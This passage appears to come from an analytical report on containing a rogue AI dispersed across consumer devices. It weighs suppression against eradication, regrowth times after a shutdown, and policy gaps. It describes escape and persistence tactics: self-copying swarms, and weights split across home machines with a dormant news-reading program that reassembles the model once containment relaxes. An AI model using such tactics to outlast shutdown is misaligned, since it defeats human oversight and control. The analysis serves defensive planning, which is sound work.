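One of his scenarios closely matches a dispersed AI. In it, a swarm of modestly capable agents runs on cloud servers and consumer devices, and is hard to eradicate because the agents are everywhere and keep copying themselves. He warns that shutting down networks and data centres may not reach an AI that has moved onto consumer machines.

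Gruetzemacher also imagines how such an AI might outlast containment. Before its defeat, it splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a simple program that reads the news. When the news suggests that authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the model and gives it a prewritten prompt. He admits that the computing load and delays might be excessive. They would be for a 10-terabyte model, but a small model would avoid the problem because it could fit on one gaming PC along with the program.

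He thinks the only certain way to neutralize such an AI is to replace the equipment or keep some of the containment in place permanently, perhaps by leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected. He doubts anybody would do this unless the disaster had already come close to ending civilisation.

Against an AI that defenders can't fully remove, resilience is the more promising half of the framework. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that robots should stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission built into their hardware, and that power stations should have physical off switches that no hacker can bypass. Governments could also monitor the equipment used to engineer pathogens. These measures would raise the level of ability an AI needs to cause a catastrophe, whether or not anyone finds its copies. Stocks of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly,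 so leaders would be more willing to order one.

The framework doesn't cover how to detect an escaped AI and confirm what it is. That is a serious gap for a dispersed AI, since the exercise's participants struggled most with those tasks. The framework also includes little about cooperation between countries.

### Suppression or eradication

If an AI loses its dangerous abilities when it is dispersed, suppression is enough and Gruetzemacher's rule excludes every extreme measure. Fraud and break-ins by 22,500 small models could cost a great deal, but much less than cutting the world off from the internet.

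A shutdown would not buy much time either. Suppose that it ended with one working copy still on a machine somewhere. Growing from one copy back to 22,500 takes about 14.5 doublings, so

time to regrow = 14.5 × doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to regrow |
|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | Palisade's simulator, with unlimited targets | 13 hours |
| 28 hours | Zhou and Freeman's fastest estimate for cheap television boxes | 17 days |
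| 150 hours | their slowest estimate | 3 months |

All three figures assume that the first copy does not fail before it spreads. If the shutdown gave people time to update their computers, regrowth would be slower still. But most of that slowdown would come from the security updates, which people can install without an internet shutdown.

If persistence alone is dangerous, defenders have to find every copy. To have a 95% chance of removing all of 22,500 copies, their chance of missing each one could be no more than about 1 in 440,000, assuming the outcomes are independent. The task would be easier if the copies shared a weakness, but defenders would still not know that they had succeeded, because they could not detect a file on an unplugged drive. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point makes a similar point about AI in general in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.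 She says that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

The case for the extreme measures is therefore weak on either view. They are unnecessary if the copies are harmless, and they fail to eradicate the AI if one surviving copy is enough to bring it back. They make sense only in the emergency Vermeer assumes, when the AI is already causing a catastrophe and even a temporary interruption is worth the damage. Vermeer told Vox that in such circumstances "We have only bad options left to us." However, he thinks an extinction-level catastrophe is unlikely.

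### What suppression would require

Suppression is easier than eradication because it works on copies that nobody has found. Removing a copy stops only that copy from spreading, but fixing a security flaw makes it harder for every copy to spread.

At Palisade's 33% success rate, a copy needs about three attempts to replace itself. If updates made nine in ten of its targets immune, it would need about 30 attempts, and defenders would have ten times as long to remove it. Defenders would have to keep issuing updates for new flaws, because an AI like Guan and colleagues' worm could learn to exploit them from published warnings. They would also have to watch for regrowth, ideally with monitoring that could detect it at a few hundred copies rather than a few million.

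Most of the plans that governments are now discussing don't address an AI spread across consumer hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down dangerous systems, according to ITPro. That would help with a model on the developer's own servers, but not with a copy on a stranger's computer. Three US agencies have also published ten practices for handling rogue AI agents, which *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes as voluntary.

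Cutting the power is no quicker. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut power even to a moderately dangerous AI on hardware they could identify. The first obstacle the paper lists is locating the AI, which is even harder when it runs in private homes.

Controls on chips might help in the long run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that authorities could stop a chip by withholding its licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that existing versions would need to be made harder to bypass. The proposal concerns advanced AI chips, and extending it to gaming cards would not affect cards that people already own. On the middle estimate, about 4.5 million gaming computers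 have enough memory to run a 27-billion-parameter model, and many will be in use for years.

Many security specialists expect AI to do most of this work. Most of them think only AI can deal with the harm from open-weight models that anyone can already download, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. Somebody would still have to pay for the work every year, and FireEye's money for blocking Srizbi ran out within weeks.

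How long defenders must keep suppressing the AI depends mostly on which models other people release. While companies keep releasing free models, a stolen frontier model loses its advantage within about a year. After that, defenders would need the same protections against criminals using downloaded models, so suppressing the AI would become a permanent part of ordinary computer security.

The answer changes if governments halt AI development and stop the release of new open weights. A hidden frontier model would then keep its advantage, and its survival could weaken the halt, as one commenter argued in the 2024 dispute. Defenders would have to keep watching for as long as a copy might exist. If an AI had left twenty files on separate drives and each drive had a one-in-ten chance of failing each year, the last file would survive about 34 years on average.
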